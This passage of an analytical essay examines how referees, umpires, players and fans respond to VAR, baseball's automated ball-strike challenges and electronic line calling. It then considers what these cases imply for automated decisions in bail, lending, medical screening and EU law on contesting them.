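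Friendship and professional loyalty complicate the relationship between referees and video assistant referees (VARs). One Israeli referee thought VARs made mistakes because they wanted to please the referee on the field. Another said being the VAR was more stressful than refereeing because he was making decisions for someone else. Some referees had begun leaving difficult calls to the VAR.

The Israeli association also gave referees a reason to resist correction, because a referee who changed an important decision at the monitor received a low mark for the match. Over 212 matches, referees changed their decision in 55 of 80 reviews (69%), compared with 95% in the Premier League. The marks may have contributed to the lower rate, but so did bad advice. The VARs were wrong in 20 of their 98 interventions, and only nine of the 25 decisions that referees kept were mistakes.

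Assessors could avoid this problem by marking down the original error whether or not the referee corrects it, so that the referee gains nothing by refusing to correct it. Israel's refereeing committee instead suspended some referees for one to three matches, which cost them money, and suspended VARs for serious errors. Samuel and colleagues found that referees came to mistrust the committee because it was both teaching them the system and punishing them for misusing it.

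Since 2023, referees in some competitions have also announced review results over the stadium loudspeakers. This tells the crowd what happened, but the referee has to publicly explain a changed decision that a colleague may have prompted.

### What the umpires' union agreed to

Major League Baseball had to negotiate an agreement with its umpires' union before it could use ABS in the major leagues. Commissioner Rob Manfred acknowledged in November 2024 that the system was "a term and condition of employment", as Blum (2024) reported in *MLB will test robot umpires at 13 spring training ballparks*.

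A month later, MLB and the umpires' union reached a tentative five-year contract running through 2029. Bleacher Report says ABS was among the last issues they worked on, and Field Level Media reports that the agreement added provisions for adopting ABS. In *MLB reaches new CBA agreement with Umpires Association* (2024), the union called the deal "a fair contract" and said the league had treated umpires with respect.

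The union agreed to the system, but umpires didn't necessarily like it. The only umpire on the rules committee appears to have voted against challenges in September 2025. Several league executives told Wang and colleagues that some umpires would prefer full automation, because nobody could then scrutinise each of their calls. That account is second-hand, and *The MLB's Automated Ball-Strike System* predicts that the union would oppose full automation. Both could be true, since an umpire might want to escape the scrutiny while the union worries about giving up a central part of the job.

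Umpires have well-paid jobs to protect, with average pay of more than $300,000 a season according to PressBox. They keep all their duties under a challenge system.

### Mistakes on the big screen

Supervisors expected the challenge system to hurt umpires' confidence. In Michigan Public's *With replay review and 'robot umps'* (2025), Jim Reynolds, who umpired in the major leagues for 24 years, worried about umpires losing confidence during a game. He said that umpiring was better than ever but that people's expectations had risen even faster.

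Cris Jones, who supervises umpires in Triple-A, said that an early reversal sometimes "snowballs" and that technology had increased umpires' anxiety "tenfold". These are his impressions from watching umpires work under challenges for several seasons, and he did not measure anxiety. Supervisors now consider how well a minor-league umpire recovers from being overruled when deciding whether to recommend a promotion.

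The prospect didn't put off everyone. More than 100 people attended the one-day umpire camp in Milwaukee where Reynolds and Jones were teaching. Several said they saw the technology as a tool for getting calls right, though they had not yet worked in front of a stadium crowd that cheered their mistakes.

Most of the umpires who have spoken publicly about ABS are retired, including Richie Garcia and Dale Scott, who never worked a major-league season under it. Garcia, who umpired from 1975 to 1999, called it "embarrassing" in Associated Press' *Ex-ump Richie Garcia worries current umps will be embarrassed*. Scott told Eggers (2026), in *The ABC's of ABS*, that the challenge system had been very successful, but that having two or three calls questioned during one batter's turn would be difficult.

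The embarrassment continues after the game, because websites rank umpires by how often players overturn their calls. FanSided's *How accurate are the World Series umpires?* (2026) used ABS records to judge the officials chosen for baseball's biggest games. These rankings are less informative than they look. By early July 2026, players had won 49 of 84 challenges against umpire Laz Díaz, or 58%, which tied him for 63rd out of 90. But an umpire with the league's average overturn rate of 54% would lose at least 49 of 84 challenges about a quarter of the time by chance.

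The number of reversals also depends on how readily teams challenge. On April 1, Minnesota challenged nine of Andy Fletcher's calls and won eight. PressBox notes that Minnesota trailed 12–1 at one point and had become very aggressive with its challenges. Fletcher clearly made a lot of mistakes that day, but an umpire who made as many in a close game might have had fewer overturned.

### Did challenges drive seven umpires out?

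In July 2026, USA Today reported that seven umpires planned to accept buyouts and retire after the season: Díaz, Fletcher, C. B. Bucknor, Lance Barksdale, Marvin Hudson, Brian O'Nora and Tony Randazzo. FanSided's *CB Bucknor's retirement proves the ABS system is already working like a charm* (2026) treated this as a success for the machine.

The evidence for that is weak. When the article appeared, none of the seven had publicly explained the decision. Bucknor had worked little under the new system because a foul ball hit his mask in April and he had not returned by July. His record was poor, with seven of nine challenged calls overturned, but nine calls are far too few to show that ABS ended his long career.

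In September, Díaz gave his reasons for retiring. He was 63 and had first umpired in the major leagues in 1995. According to 107.5 The Game's *Retiring ump Laz Diaz calls environment around MLB 'nasty'* (2026), he complained about constant scrutiny and criticism, and said the more technical game had restricted umpires. "You can't manage the game," he said. His complaints could apply to ABS challenges, but also to video replay and the umpire scorecards that circulate online, and he didn't single out ABS in the interview. ABS may have made retirement more attractive to him, but nothing he said shows that it made him leave, and the other six may have had different reasons.

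### Do machines protect officials or undermine them?

An official who makes a serious mistake may have to live with it for years, and a review can prevent that. Samuel and colleagues quote Howard Webb, a former Premier League referee, who once gave a penalty, suspected he was wrong and could only hope that Ronaldo would miss, but Ronaldo scored. In FanSided's *MLB umpires' response to ABS shows exactly why it's needed*, Ted Barrett, a major-league umpire until 2022, described being corrected by video replay, which he had worked with for years. He was relieved not to have cost a team a game, but after two reversals at first base he would start to wonder what he was doing there.

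In tennis, automation protects line judges from abuse mostly by removing them from the court. Players used to yell at Eyre, and balls often hit her. In 2024 officials in Dubai disqualified Andrey Rublev for screaming in a line judge's face. Players can't intimidate a recorded voice, but they can still turn on the chair umpire. After the system missed Sonay Kartal's shot at Wimbledon, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova accused the umpire of favouring Kartal because she was British, according to Channels TV. Determining whether officials now suffer less abuse would require counts from before and after the change.

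Baseball's challenges correct the umpire's mistakes in public. 404 Media's *You Can't Defeat the Robots* describes the crowd going wild when Eugenio Suárez twice proved Bucknor wrong. Full automation would spare umpires these public corrections, because they would only announce the machine's calls. But they would also lose the discretion that Díaz missed, and players might have less reason to respect their judgement of a pitch.

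In football, some of the blame has moved from the referee to the VAR. The Israeli referees felt that VAR had reduced the pressure on them during matches more than it had increased it, though both effects were modest. But one of them said there was "zero room for errors" in the video room, while people were more forgiving of mistakes on the field. Three referees were positive about how the change had turned out for their careers, four were neutral and four were negative. All eleven had regular sessions with the study's lead author, a psychologist who worked for their union, so referees without that support may have found the change harder.

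## What makes players and fans accept a ruling?

A ruling has legitimacy when players, officials and fans are willing to accept it as rightly made, even if it goes against them. One explanation, accuracy, is that people accept a ruling because they think it is correct. The other, procedural fairness, is that people accept a ruling if they had a chance to be heard, can see the reasons, and think the decider is neutral, treats similar cases alike and doesn't take too long. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, cites earlier research finding that people obey the law partly because they see it as procedurally just.

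### What each explanation predicts

If acceptance depends on accuracy, players and fans should prefer the system with the fewest errors. Tennis players should prefer electronic line calling (ELC) to the old challenge system, football fans should have welcomed VAR, and baseball fans should prefer full automation to a challenge system that leaves about three-quarters of wrong calls uncorrected.

The theory of procedural fairness predicts that people will like baseball's ABS challenges, because a player asks for the review and everyone sees the answer within seconds. It also predicts that they will resent VAR, because players can't ask for a review and the crowd often can't tell what the officials are looking at. Many of the arguments about the 2026 World Cup concerned the review process. Stuff's *What video review controversies in sports reveal about AI* (2026) lists disputes over whether the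 VAR should have intervened, whether the threshold was consistent and whether the process felt fair.

The prediction for ELC is unclear. ELC is fast and consistent, and its calls don't depend on who is playing, but players can no longer challenge them. Procedural fairness can explain almost any reaction to ELC unless we first say how much the chance to challenge a call matters compared with consistency.

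The two explanations also overlap, because a good procedure can persuade people that a ruling is correct. VAR almost certainly made football's main decisions more accurate, but RTÉ's *Survey reveals three quarters of fans oppose use of VAR* reports that over 70% of the supporters surveyed disagreed that it had. If accuracy affects acceptance, it must do so by changing how accurate people believe the rulings are.

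People also tend to think a procedure is fairer when it gives them what they want. *Do coaching style and game circumstances predict athletes' perceived justice* cites a study in which non-smokers thought their company's smoking ban was fairer than smokers did. Surveys conducted away from matches are therefore better evidence of what people consider fair than reactions to a disallowed goal.

### Football fans on VAR

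Most English fans supported video review before it was introduced. In a 2017 survey by the Football Supporters' Association, 74.6% favoured using video referees for game-changing decisions. Gardner, in *Almost two thirds of fans oppose VAR*, reports that 63.3% opposed VAR and 26.8% supported it when the association surveyed 9,645 fans in March and April 2023.

The association ran another online survey between February 26 and March 23, 2026, and nearly 8,000 fans of Premier League clubs responded. It asked whether, taking everything into consideration, they supported the use of VAR in football. Chelsea Supporters Group's *FSA Survey* reports that 75.7% answered no. The 2023 survey question seems to have allowed a neutral answer, and 73.2% of respondents did not say they were in favour, so opposition may have grown less than the 2026 figure suggests.

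YouGov's *59% of fans believe VAR has worked badly in the Prem* found a similarly low opinion of VAR in 2026 but little wish to abolish it. While 18% wanted the Premier League to stop using VAR, 68% wanted to keep it with changes and 12% wanted to keep it as it was. RTÉ's *Survey reveals overall negative perception of VAR* reports that the sample was 434 adults who watched the league at least fairly regularly, so the sampling error is up to about five percentage points.

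The two 2026 surveys don't necessarily contradict each other. A fan who wants VAR kept but changed could answer no when asked whether they support it. The samples also differ. About 87% of the association's respondents went to at least one home match in a typical season, and half went to more than 15. People with strong feelings about VAR were probably more likely to fill in the survey, and a large sample doesn't correct for that.

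Supporters in the stadium dislike VAR more than television viewers do. In the 2023 survey, 79.1% of match-goers rated their experience of it as poor or very poor, compared with 65.4% of television viewers. Television viewers get replays and commentary while they wait, which may explain the gap. But most of them still rated VAR poorly, so keeping the crowd better informed would probably solve only part of the problem.

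Opinion also differs between countries and sports. In a 2021 survey by Statista, 43% of fans in the United Kingdom wanted to keep VAR, a low share compared with that among fans of Europe's other major leagues. Statista's *Opinions of British adults on the efficacy of Video Assistant Referees* reports that 57% of British adults thought review technology had worked very well in tennis, the highest figure among four sports. British fans therefore don't seem to object to review technology itself.

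### Reactions during matches

Kolbinger and Knopp (2020), in *Video kills the sentiment*, collected 643,251 tweets that fans posted during 129 Premier League matches in the 2019/20 season. They trained software to pick out the tweets about VAR. The software also rated every tweet as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (1). Tweets about VAR averaged −0.64, compared with 0.08 for the rest. After a VAR incident, the average for all tweets about the match dropped and stayed lower for about 20 minutes.

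The reactions of the two teams' fans don't cancel each other out, even though each review usually helps one team and hurts the other. Kolbinger and Knopp suggest this is because people feel losses more strongly than equal gains. Satisfied fans may also have less reason to tweet.

In 28 of the 94 incidents in the study, fans were complaining that the VAR had not intervened, so angry tweets about VAR aren't always complaints about too much review. The study also can't show how angry fans would have been if the league had no VAR and a wrong decision had stood.

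### Baseball fans and players on ABS

The Seton Hall Sports Poll has asked American adults about automated ball and strike calls since 2023. Seton Hall Sports Poll's *Strong Support for World Baseball Classic and 2026 MLB Season* covers 1,536 adults in March 2026, and Seton Hall Sports Poll's *Major League Baseball Popularity Grows for the New Season* covers 1,506 in March 2025 and gives the earlier results:

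| Date | What the poll asked | MLB fans who said yes or agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Whether they agreed with using robot umpires for all pitch calls | 52% |
| 2024 | The same | 48% |
| March 2025 | Whether they would like to see ABS in the regular season | 47% |
| October 2025 | Whether they were looking forward to ABS in the 2026 season | 45% |
| March 2026 | The same | 42% |

The polls are weak evidence for the pollsters' claim that support is waning, because they changed the question twice and the early version described full automation rather than challenges. The only recent figures that use the same wording are 45% and 42%, a difference small enough that it could be chance. Some fans who weren't looking forward to ABS may also have had no strong view. Talker Research's *38% of Americans support Major League Baseball's new ABS system*, a 2026 survey of 2,000 Americans, found that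 42% were undecided.

Fans who had seen the challenge system were more enthusiastic. At spring training games in 2025, 69% of those surveyed preferred it to umpires alone. They may have liked it because they had watched it work, but the league ran the survey at its own games and offered only those two choices.

Fans and players have been less keen on full automation. In the league's 2024 surveys, 23% of fans chose it, fewer than chose umpires alone. Only 8% chose it in the survey that, according to Michigan Public (2025), polled Triple-A players and field staff. Accuracy alone doesn't easily explain these results, since full automation leaves the fewest errors by the league's own definition of the strike zone. But the results don't prove that players wanted the right to challenge, since they may have disliked the automated zone or wanted to protect pitch framing.

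Most of the evidence on what players thought of the 2026 season comes from interviews. At the All-Star Game in July, Toronto pitcher Dylan Cease said he enjoyed the system when a ruling favoured him and disliked it when one didn't, but had come to accept it (107.5 The Game, *MLB stars praise ABS for more than just accuracy*, 2026). He didn't enjoy losing a challenge but didn't feel wronged by it, which is close to what legitimacy means. Most of the players there felt similarly, though All-Stars speaking at a league event aren't a representative sample.

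The evidence from tennis also comes mostly from press conferences, where players have disagreed about whether to trust ELC. Some of their objections have little to do with accuracy. After his Wimbledon quarter-final in 2025, Karen Khachanov said he preferred line umpires because the court felt too big and players too alone without them, according to RNZ's *I prefer line umpires, says Khachanov, after another Wimbledon error* (2025). He also complained about the machine's mistakes, so better tracking might only partly satisfy him.

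### The same decision from a person or a machine

In surveys, people who compare human and automated officiating are usually comparing different rulings as well. Experiments can keep the ruling the same and change only whether a human or a machine makes it.

The results in baseball conflict. *Who made the decisions* (Jang, Kang and Kang, 2021) found that people rated human umpires' calls as fairer and more credible than robot umpires' calls, though the difference shrank when the robot had human-like characteristics. Another 2021 study, by Hong and colleagues, found that fans thought robot calls were fairer because a robot has no human prejudices, even when the calls' accuracy was uncertain.

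In *Baseball Fans' Evaluations of Robot Umpire*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) directly tested whether fans judge calls differently depending on who has final authority. They showed 223 American fans clips from a minor-league game in which a machine called the pitches. Some fans first read that the human umpire always had to follow the machine if the two disagreed, and the others read that the umpire could always correct it. The fans then rated how accurate, believable and fair the calls were on a seven-point scale.

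Who had the final say made almost no difference overall. The study's group estimates average about 5.9 when the machine had authority and 5.8 when the human did. Fans' general trust in technology mattered more, with averages of about 6.2 for high trust and 5.5 for low trust.

Fans' ratings also depended on how the researchers described the machine. When it had the final say, fans with high trust in technology rated its calls 6.4 if they had read about its expertise in video analysis and 5.9 if they had read about its experience in baseball. Fans with low trust rated them 5.4 and 5.9, respectively. None of the fans had a team at stake, so their ratings may not predict how they would react if their team lost a match.

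People's reactions may depend on whether the decision hurts them. In one experiment in *For Me or Against Me?*, people received a favourable or unfavourable decision from either a human resources manager or an AI system. They rated the two about equally fair when the decision was favourable, but thought the AI was fairer when it was unfavourable. This may be because people who lose find it easier to suspect a manager of bias than a machine.

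In baseball, the suspicion that officials are biased has some basis, since umpires have favoured star players. Popular Science reports a study in which South Korea's top hitters did worse in 2024, when the league automated its calls. This may be because they lost favourable treatment from umpires, but the shape of the strike zone also changed that year.

Chen and colleagues found the opposite preference in two experiments on legal cases, where people rated human judges as fairer than AI judges. The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and when its decisions were easier to interpret. But people preferred the human more because they believed a human judge would be more accurate and thorough than because they doubted the parties would feel heard. These results support both explanations. Changing the procedure made the AI seem fairer, but people cared about the procedure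 partly because they expected it to produce better decisions.

Showing people the reasons for a decision can also lead them to accept a wrong one. Lee and colleagues' study of baseball's called strike zone cites research by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct. An animation of a pitch could have the same effect. TSN's *Best, worst automated balls-and-strikes challenges from opening week* counts a dozen challenges in the first 47 games of 2026 on pitches within the system's stated margin of error, but describes the system as passing "the eye test".

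### Why people enjoy one review and resent another

A fast baseball challenge differs from a long football check in several ways at once:

| Review | Usual wait | What the crowd sees | Who asks | Fact or judgement | Does it interrupt a celebration? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis challenge | 20–30 seconds | An animation, on courts with a big screen | A player | Fact | Rarely |
| ABS challenge | About 15 seconds | An animation | A player | Fact | Rarely |
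| Goal-line technology | Almost none | The referee's decision | Nobody | Fact | No |
| VAR, offside before a goal | From seconds to minutes | Notices and some replays | The VAR | Mostly fact | Often |
| VAR, red card | From seconds to minutes | Notices and some replays | The VAR | Judgement | Rarely |

Goal-line technology shows that people can accept a machine's ruling without an animation or a right to ask for a review. In the Football Supporters' Association's 2026 survey, 93% of respondents wanted to keep it. The technology is fast, deals with a question of fact and doesn't make fans wait to celebrate, but the survey can't show which of these matters most.

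People think VAR works better for questions of fact than for questions of judgement. In YouGov's 2026 poll, 80% said VAR had been good at confirming whether the ball had crossed the line and 58% said the same of offside, but 58% said it had worked badly for penalties. *Football Fan Aggression* suggests having a small committee vote on fouls in important matches, which might seem fairer than relying on one person's opinion. But a committee wouldn't end the argument, because the Premier League's incident panel often splits 3–2.

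Fans don't necessarily want VAR most where they think it works best. YouGov's respondents rated it poorly for penalties and fouls, yet only 22% to 24% thought the league shouldn't use it for them. Most thought VAR handled offside well, but offside was among the more contentious uses, with 64% in favour. This suggests that support for VAR doesn't depend only on how accurate fans think it is.

Match-goers in the association's survey narrowly supported using VAR for red cards, which depend on judgement, but opposed it for offside, which is mostly factual. This may be because an offside check can cancel a goal that fans are already celebrating, while a red-card check usually can't. In the survey, 91.7% said VAR had taken away the spontaneous joy of celebrating. Anger at very close offside rulings may also contribute. Michigan Public's *At the World Cup, has 'VAR' gone too far?* (2026) describes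 repeated stoppages at the tournament for offside checks, some of which led to rulings that fans and teams thought ludicrous.

The effect of lost celebrations is hard to separate from that of slow decisions. Fewer than 3% of the association's respondents agreed that officials reached decisions in a reasonable time. The Premier League shortened its average delay over two seasons, but the share of YouGov's respondents who thought VAR was working badly stayed the same. The reduction in delay may have been too small to notice, or fans may care more about the few very long waits. Even a quick check can spoil a celebration if supporters have learned not to trust a goal until the match restarts.

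Giving fans better information about rulings would help, but probably not enough to make them accept VAR. The league's referees now announce the results of VAR reviews in the stadium. In the association's survey, 58% of respondents wanted to keep the announcements, but most still opposed VAR. Statista's *How to Improve VAR?* reports that 45% of UK fans wanted to see replays on stadium screens and 42% wanted to hear the video officials' discussions.

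It is also unclear how much it matters who asks for the review. In the association's survey, 47.2% supported a challenge system with a limited number of VAR interventions per match. Some probably liked letting teams request reviews, while others just wanted fewer reviews.

The stakes may also matter. Most ABS challenges change one pitch, whereas a VAR review can remove the only goal of a match. A baseball challenge also comes during a break between pitches and gives the crowd something to look forward to. Newsday describes stadium screens and home televisions showing the animation as soon as a player challenges, and TSN calls it "a little mystery box". When Eugenio Suárez overturned two strikeout calls in a row, a commentator said the crowd cheered louder than it had for two home runs. A goal check gives the scoring team's fans nothing new to hope for, because at best they keep the goal.

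The best way to separate these causes would be to change one at a time. A league could show live replays in randomly chosen stadiums, then survey the crowds there and elsewhere. It could also compare VAR with Football Video Support, in which coaches request reviews but the standard for changing a decision is the same. That comparison would be less exact because Football Video Support usually has fewer cameras.

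### Does the umpire's call make it so?

Wang and colleagues retell an old joke about three baseball umpires. The first says, "I call them as I see them." The second says, "I call them as they are." The third says, "They ain't nothin' until I call 'em." The first two think an umpire tries to report a fact about each pitch. The third, whose line is usually attributed to the umpire Bill Klem, thinks the call itself makes the pitch a ball or a strike.

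The third umpire's view is partly right, because an official's call determines what happens next whether or not it is correct. When Cory Blaser called strike three on Geraldo Perdomo in the 2026 World Baseball Classic, Perdomo was out and the game was over, and no measurement could change that.

But if the call also settled where the pitch went, an umpire could never make a mistake. Leagues couldn't train umpires to be more accurate, and Perdomo would have had nothing to complain about. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished a ruling that is final from one that is infallible. A scorer is supposed to apply the scoring rule, so the scorer's decision can be wrong even though it is final. This differs from a game in which the score is whatever the scorer says.

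The third umpire has a better case when the rule is vague. Before baseball defined an exact strike zone, there may have been no fact about whether some pitches near its edge were strikes, so umpires partly decided where the edge was. The same is true of a borderline careless tackle. It is much less true in tennis, where the line is painted on the court.

Wang and colleagues compare a machine like ABS to the third umpire, but Hart's distinction applies to machines too, because their rulings can be final without being infallible.

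Someone who thinks a ruling is correct simply because the official made it has no mistake to accept. Everyone else needs a reason to accept a ruling they believe is wrong, such as the need to finish the match, or confidence that the official was impartial and that mistakes will not always favour the same side.

### Is human error part of the game?

In the March 2026 Seton Hall poll, 73% of MLB fans agreed with the statement "I accept human error as part of MLB umpiring." People can accept something without valuing it, as they accept rain delays. In the same poll, 42% were looking forward to ABS, which would correct some of that error, so at least 15% both accepted human error and looked forward to ABS.

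Some people think errors make sport better. Meg Leta Jones and Karen Levy, who studied how different sports use technology, argue that fans don't want perfect enforcement, according to Popular Science's *Before trying robot judges, let's learn from robot referees*. In their view, bad calls create drama and give players adversity to overcome.

Pierluigi Collina, FIFA's head of referees, takes the opposite view. In remarks quoted by EssentiallySports, he said it would be a pity if "an honest mistake made by the decision-maker" settled a competition instead of what the players did. Drama is a weak defence of any particular error, because spectators are entertained while one player or team suffers the consequences. Players already face plenty of adversity from opponents, injuries and the weather.

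Players accept some undeserved luck, such as a tennis ball that clips the net and drops over, but nobody chooses that kind of luck. When a sport could easily correct a mistake and chooses not to, the loser can reasonably blame the sport. The argument for leaving errors alone is therefore stronger in football, where corrections can cause delays and spoil celebrations, than in baseball, where they take a few seconds.

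A more convincing defence is that some valuable parts of sport depend on people making the decisions, which makes some errors unavoidable. Jones gives the example of golf, in which players call their own fouls. Video review during play might catch more offences, but it would take away a practice that relies on players' honesty.

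## How far does the evidence from sport apply to other decisions made with AI?

Jones and Levy studied golf and other sports to understand how people feel about automated law enforcement. Jones told Popular Science that it is hard to find out what people think of traffic cameras or courtroom software, but that they have detailed opinions about technology in sport. Other researchers have drawn lessons from line calls and strike zones for courts, lenders and hospitals, but those lessons apply only where the decisions are similar in relevant ways.

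### What researchers have inferred from sport

*Sporting Chances* (Jones and Levy, 2018) traces resistance to automated officiating to six values that imperfect human enforcement can serve: drama, adversity, custom, integrity, humanity and dignity. It suggests that these values may help explain public attitudes to automation elsewhere. This is a modest claim about attitudes, and even so, only some of the values apply widely. Spectators pay for drama and adversity, but drama does not help a defendant at a bail hearing. Dignity and humanity, however, matter at least as much in a courtroom as in sport.

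Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, gave Popular Science the example of jaywalking, which was then illegal in both Seattle and New York but much less likely to get someone into trouble in New York. Imperfect enforcement may suit a city, but it also lets officers choose whom to stop. Baseball umpires used similar freedom to favour star hitters.

Wang and colleagues infer from baseball that automating even a clear rule involves choices about what the rule will be, and that people are then subject to the machine's version. Major League Baseball (MLB) took seven years to decide how a machine should call balls and strikes, although Chief Justice John Roberts, at his Senate confirmation hearing, had compared a judge to an umpire "calling balls and strikes" as if that meant simply applying a rule. Similar choices arise with speed cameras. Many fine only drivers who exceed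 the limit by several miles per hour, partly to allow for calibration errors and partly because police officers rarely stop anyone for going one mile per hour over. On social media, users learn what the moderation software removes and look for ways around it.

The first half of this inference is well supported. The strike zone should have been one of the easiest rules to automate, so a rule against hate speech will probably need more interpretation. The second half is riskier to apply outside sport, because MLB wrote its own rule and could replace it, while a benefits office applies a law that somebody else made. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* gives the example of a disability benefit that depends on "medical necessity". Applicants should be able to prove it with relevant factors that the software left out. If the software's version became the rule, they would have no other standard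 to appeal to.

Madison (2021), in *Fair Play*, uses football as a model of the courtroom, with the referee as the judge and VAR as an algorithm that assists the judge. The second comparison is weak because a VAR is a person with a referee's training. Referees' readiness to follow a VAR shows how they treat a colleague's advice, and they might treat software differently.

Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, the latest version of their tennis study. They infer that an organisation can't judge how much a review system would help by counting the mistakes people make now, because review may change which mistakes they make. Their reasoning requires only that people care about being corrected and mind some corrections more than others, which is probably true of judges and doctors too.

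The size and direction of the change may not carry over to other decisions. Hawk-Eye is nearly perfect at its task, so an official can hardly blame it for a reversal, but a doctor overruled by less reliable software might reasonably think the software was wrong. The pool of tennis umpires also stayed much the same during the study, while in another profession the people who most dislike being corrected might leave.

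### Why a line call is an unusual decision

A ball or strike call has a known right answer once the league has defined the zone. Without a known right answer, nobody can calculate an error rate or show that a machine is more accurate than a person. The answer also arrives within seconds, soon enough to change the result. Both teams see the pitch and start with the same number of challenges. Mistakes rarely harm anyone outside the game, and the league can rewrite the rule if it doesn't like the results.

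Other decisions meet these conditions to different degrees:

| | Ball or strike | Release before trial | Loan application | Cancer screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone check the decision? | Yes, on every pitch | Only partly, and only if the defendant goes free | Only partly, and only if the applicant gets the loan | Often, but it may take further tests |
| How long does that take? | Seconds | Weeks or months | Months or years | Days to years |
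| Can the affected person spot a mistake? | Often | Sometimes, if they can see the evidence | Sometimes, if they can see the data | Rarely |
| Who else may suffer from a mistake? | Hardly anyone | Victims of crime, the defendant's family | The lender, the applicant's family | The patient's family |
| Who can change the rule? | The league | Lawmakers and courts | The lender, within the law | Health authorities and doctors |

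Sport doesn't always meet the conditions either. There may be no agreed right call on a football tackle, so the disputes over VAR are a better guide to decisions that need judgement than baseball's challenges are.

Wang and colleagues argue that systems with higher stakes deserve at least as much testing as baseball's, and contrast its seven years of trials with the faster introduction of educational software in schools. That standard is reasonable, but trials of higher-stakes systems would be harder to run. When MLB tried a poor strike zone in the minor leagues, it mostly caused extra walks or strikeouts, whereas a court that tried a poor rule would jail people who should have gone home.

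### Releasing a defendant before trial

After an arrest, a judge may have to decide whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In many American courts, the judge considers whether the defendant, if released, would come back for trial or commit another crime. Some courts give the judge a risk score calculated from records of earlier defendants.

Suppose judges in one city release 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 105 of those released (15%) miss court or commit a crime. Nobody knows what the failure rate would have been among the 300 they detained, because people in jail have no chance to miss court. Releasing everyone would have led to 105 failures if all 300 had behaved well, and 405 if none had. The records would look the same whether the judges had picked out the most dangerous defendants or jailed 300 people unnecessarily.

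Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Hawk-Eye avoids it because it measures where the ball landed regardless of what the official called or whether a player challenged. Tennis still has a small version of the problem, since nobody can know how a rally would have ended if a wrong "out" call hadn't stopped it.

Comparing judges helps somewhat. If a lenient judge and a strict one receive similar cases, the lenient judge's records show what happens to some of the people the strict judge would have detained. The comparison can't show what would have happened if people whom every judge detains had been released.

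The judge may also have information that the software lacks. For example, two defendants may have identical records, but one has a sister in court who offers him a room and promises to drive him to the trial. The other has told a police officer that he plans to leave the state. The judge releases the first and detains the second. If the software is trained only on the outcomes of people who were released, it will predict that defendants with this record return for trial, and it will recommend releasing the second man too.

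When a judge and the software disagree, Almog and colleagues note, the judge isn't necessarily wrong. The judge may have relevant information that the software lacks, but can also be swayed by things that don't matter, such as a defendant's surly manner. In tennis, an official has hardly any private information that could justify calling a ball out when it landed in.

Even with a perfect estimate of the risk, a judge would still have to decide how much risk justifies detention. As with a line judge's call, that depends on how harmful each mistake is. Someone who thinks it is twice as harmful to release a person who then flees or commits a crime as to jail one who would have behaved well will detain defendants whose risk is above 33%, while someone who thinks the reverse will set the threshold at 67%. They will disagree about a defendant with a 50% risk even though they accept the same estimate.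 The law also limits when a court may detain someone. "Dangerousness" has no precise legal meaning, according to a study of bail reform by Koepke and Robinson that Wang and colleagues cite.

Copying baseball's system would let a defendant appeal a judge's detention order to the software, whose answer would be binding. If both sides had the same right, as teams do, a prosecutor could also use it to jail someone the judge wanted to release. Nobody could check the software's ruling against what would have happened under the opposite ruling. Unlike baseball teams, the two sides are also unequal, because the state has investigators and the defendant may be arguing from a cell.

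Tennis officials lean away from the mistakes they most dislike having exposed, and judges deciding bail probably do too. The public may blame a judge if a released defendant commits a serious crime, but nobody finds out if a jailed defendant would have returned to court. That gives a cautious judge a reason to detain. Almog and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Albright in which lenient bail recommendations influenced judges even when the risk information was the same. One explanation is that a recommendation gives the judge some protection from blame if the release goes badly.

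### Loans and medical scans

Lenders have a similar problem, because they never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. But a lender can get some of the missing information by approving a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse, at the cost of some bad loans. A court would find it much harder to justify releasing defendants at random.

Medicine is closer to line calling in one respect, since a patient either has a tumour or doesn't, and further tests can often show which. But doctors don't do a biopsy on everyone whose scan looks clear, so missed tumours may stay hidden for years. The two mistakes also differ in harm, because a false alarm leads to worry and more tests, while a missed cancer can be fatal.

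A challenge system would work badly for medical scans. Baseball players corrected only about a quarter of wrong calls even though they stood beside the plate, and most patients can't read a scan at all. Checking every scan automatically, as VARs check every goal, would suit medicine better. But it wouldn't guarantee better decisions, because the doctor would still have to weigh the software's opinion. Almog and colleagues cite Agarwal and colleagues' experiment with radiologists as evidence that giving people AI predictions doesn't necessarily improve their average performance.

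### Legal rights to contest an automated decision

In baseball, a player appeals from a person to a machine. European law mostly provides for an appeal in the other direction.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. Under Article 22, an organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can contest the decision, give their point of view and ask for a human to intervene.

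The word "solely" leaves a gap, because Article 22 may not apply if an employee considers the software's advice and then decides. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It ruled that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Article 22 generally wouldn't cover a bail hearing, because a separate EU directive covers criminal justice. That directive also requires that human intervention be available when a law permits a fully automated decision.

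The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology laws. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, explains that the article would set out when organisations may make automated decisions, rather than give people a right not to be subject to them. A company could also treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions.

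The EU's data protection authorities want to keep the prohibition in principle, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. In their press release, they asked for clarification to make the changes "meaningful and legally sound" (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). The existing article still applies. National governments agreed on a negotiating position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Four days later, Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) reported that the European Parliament did not yet have one.

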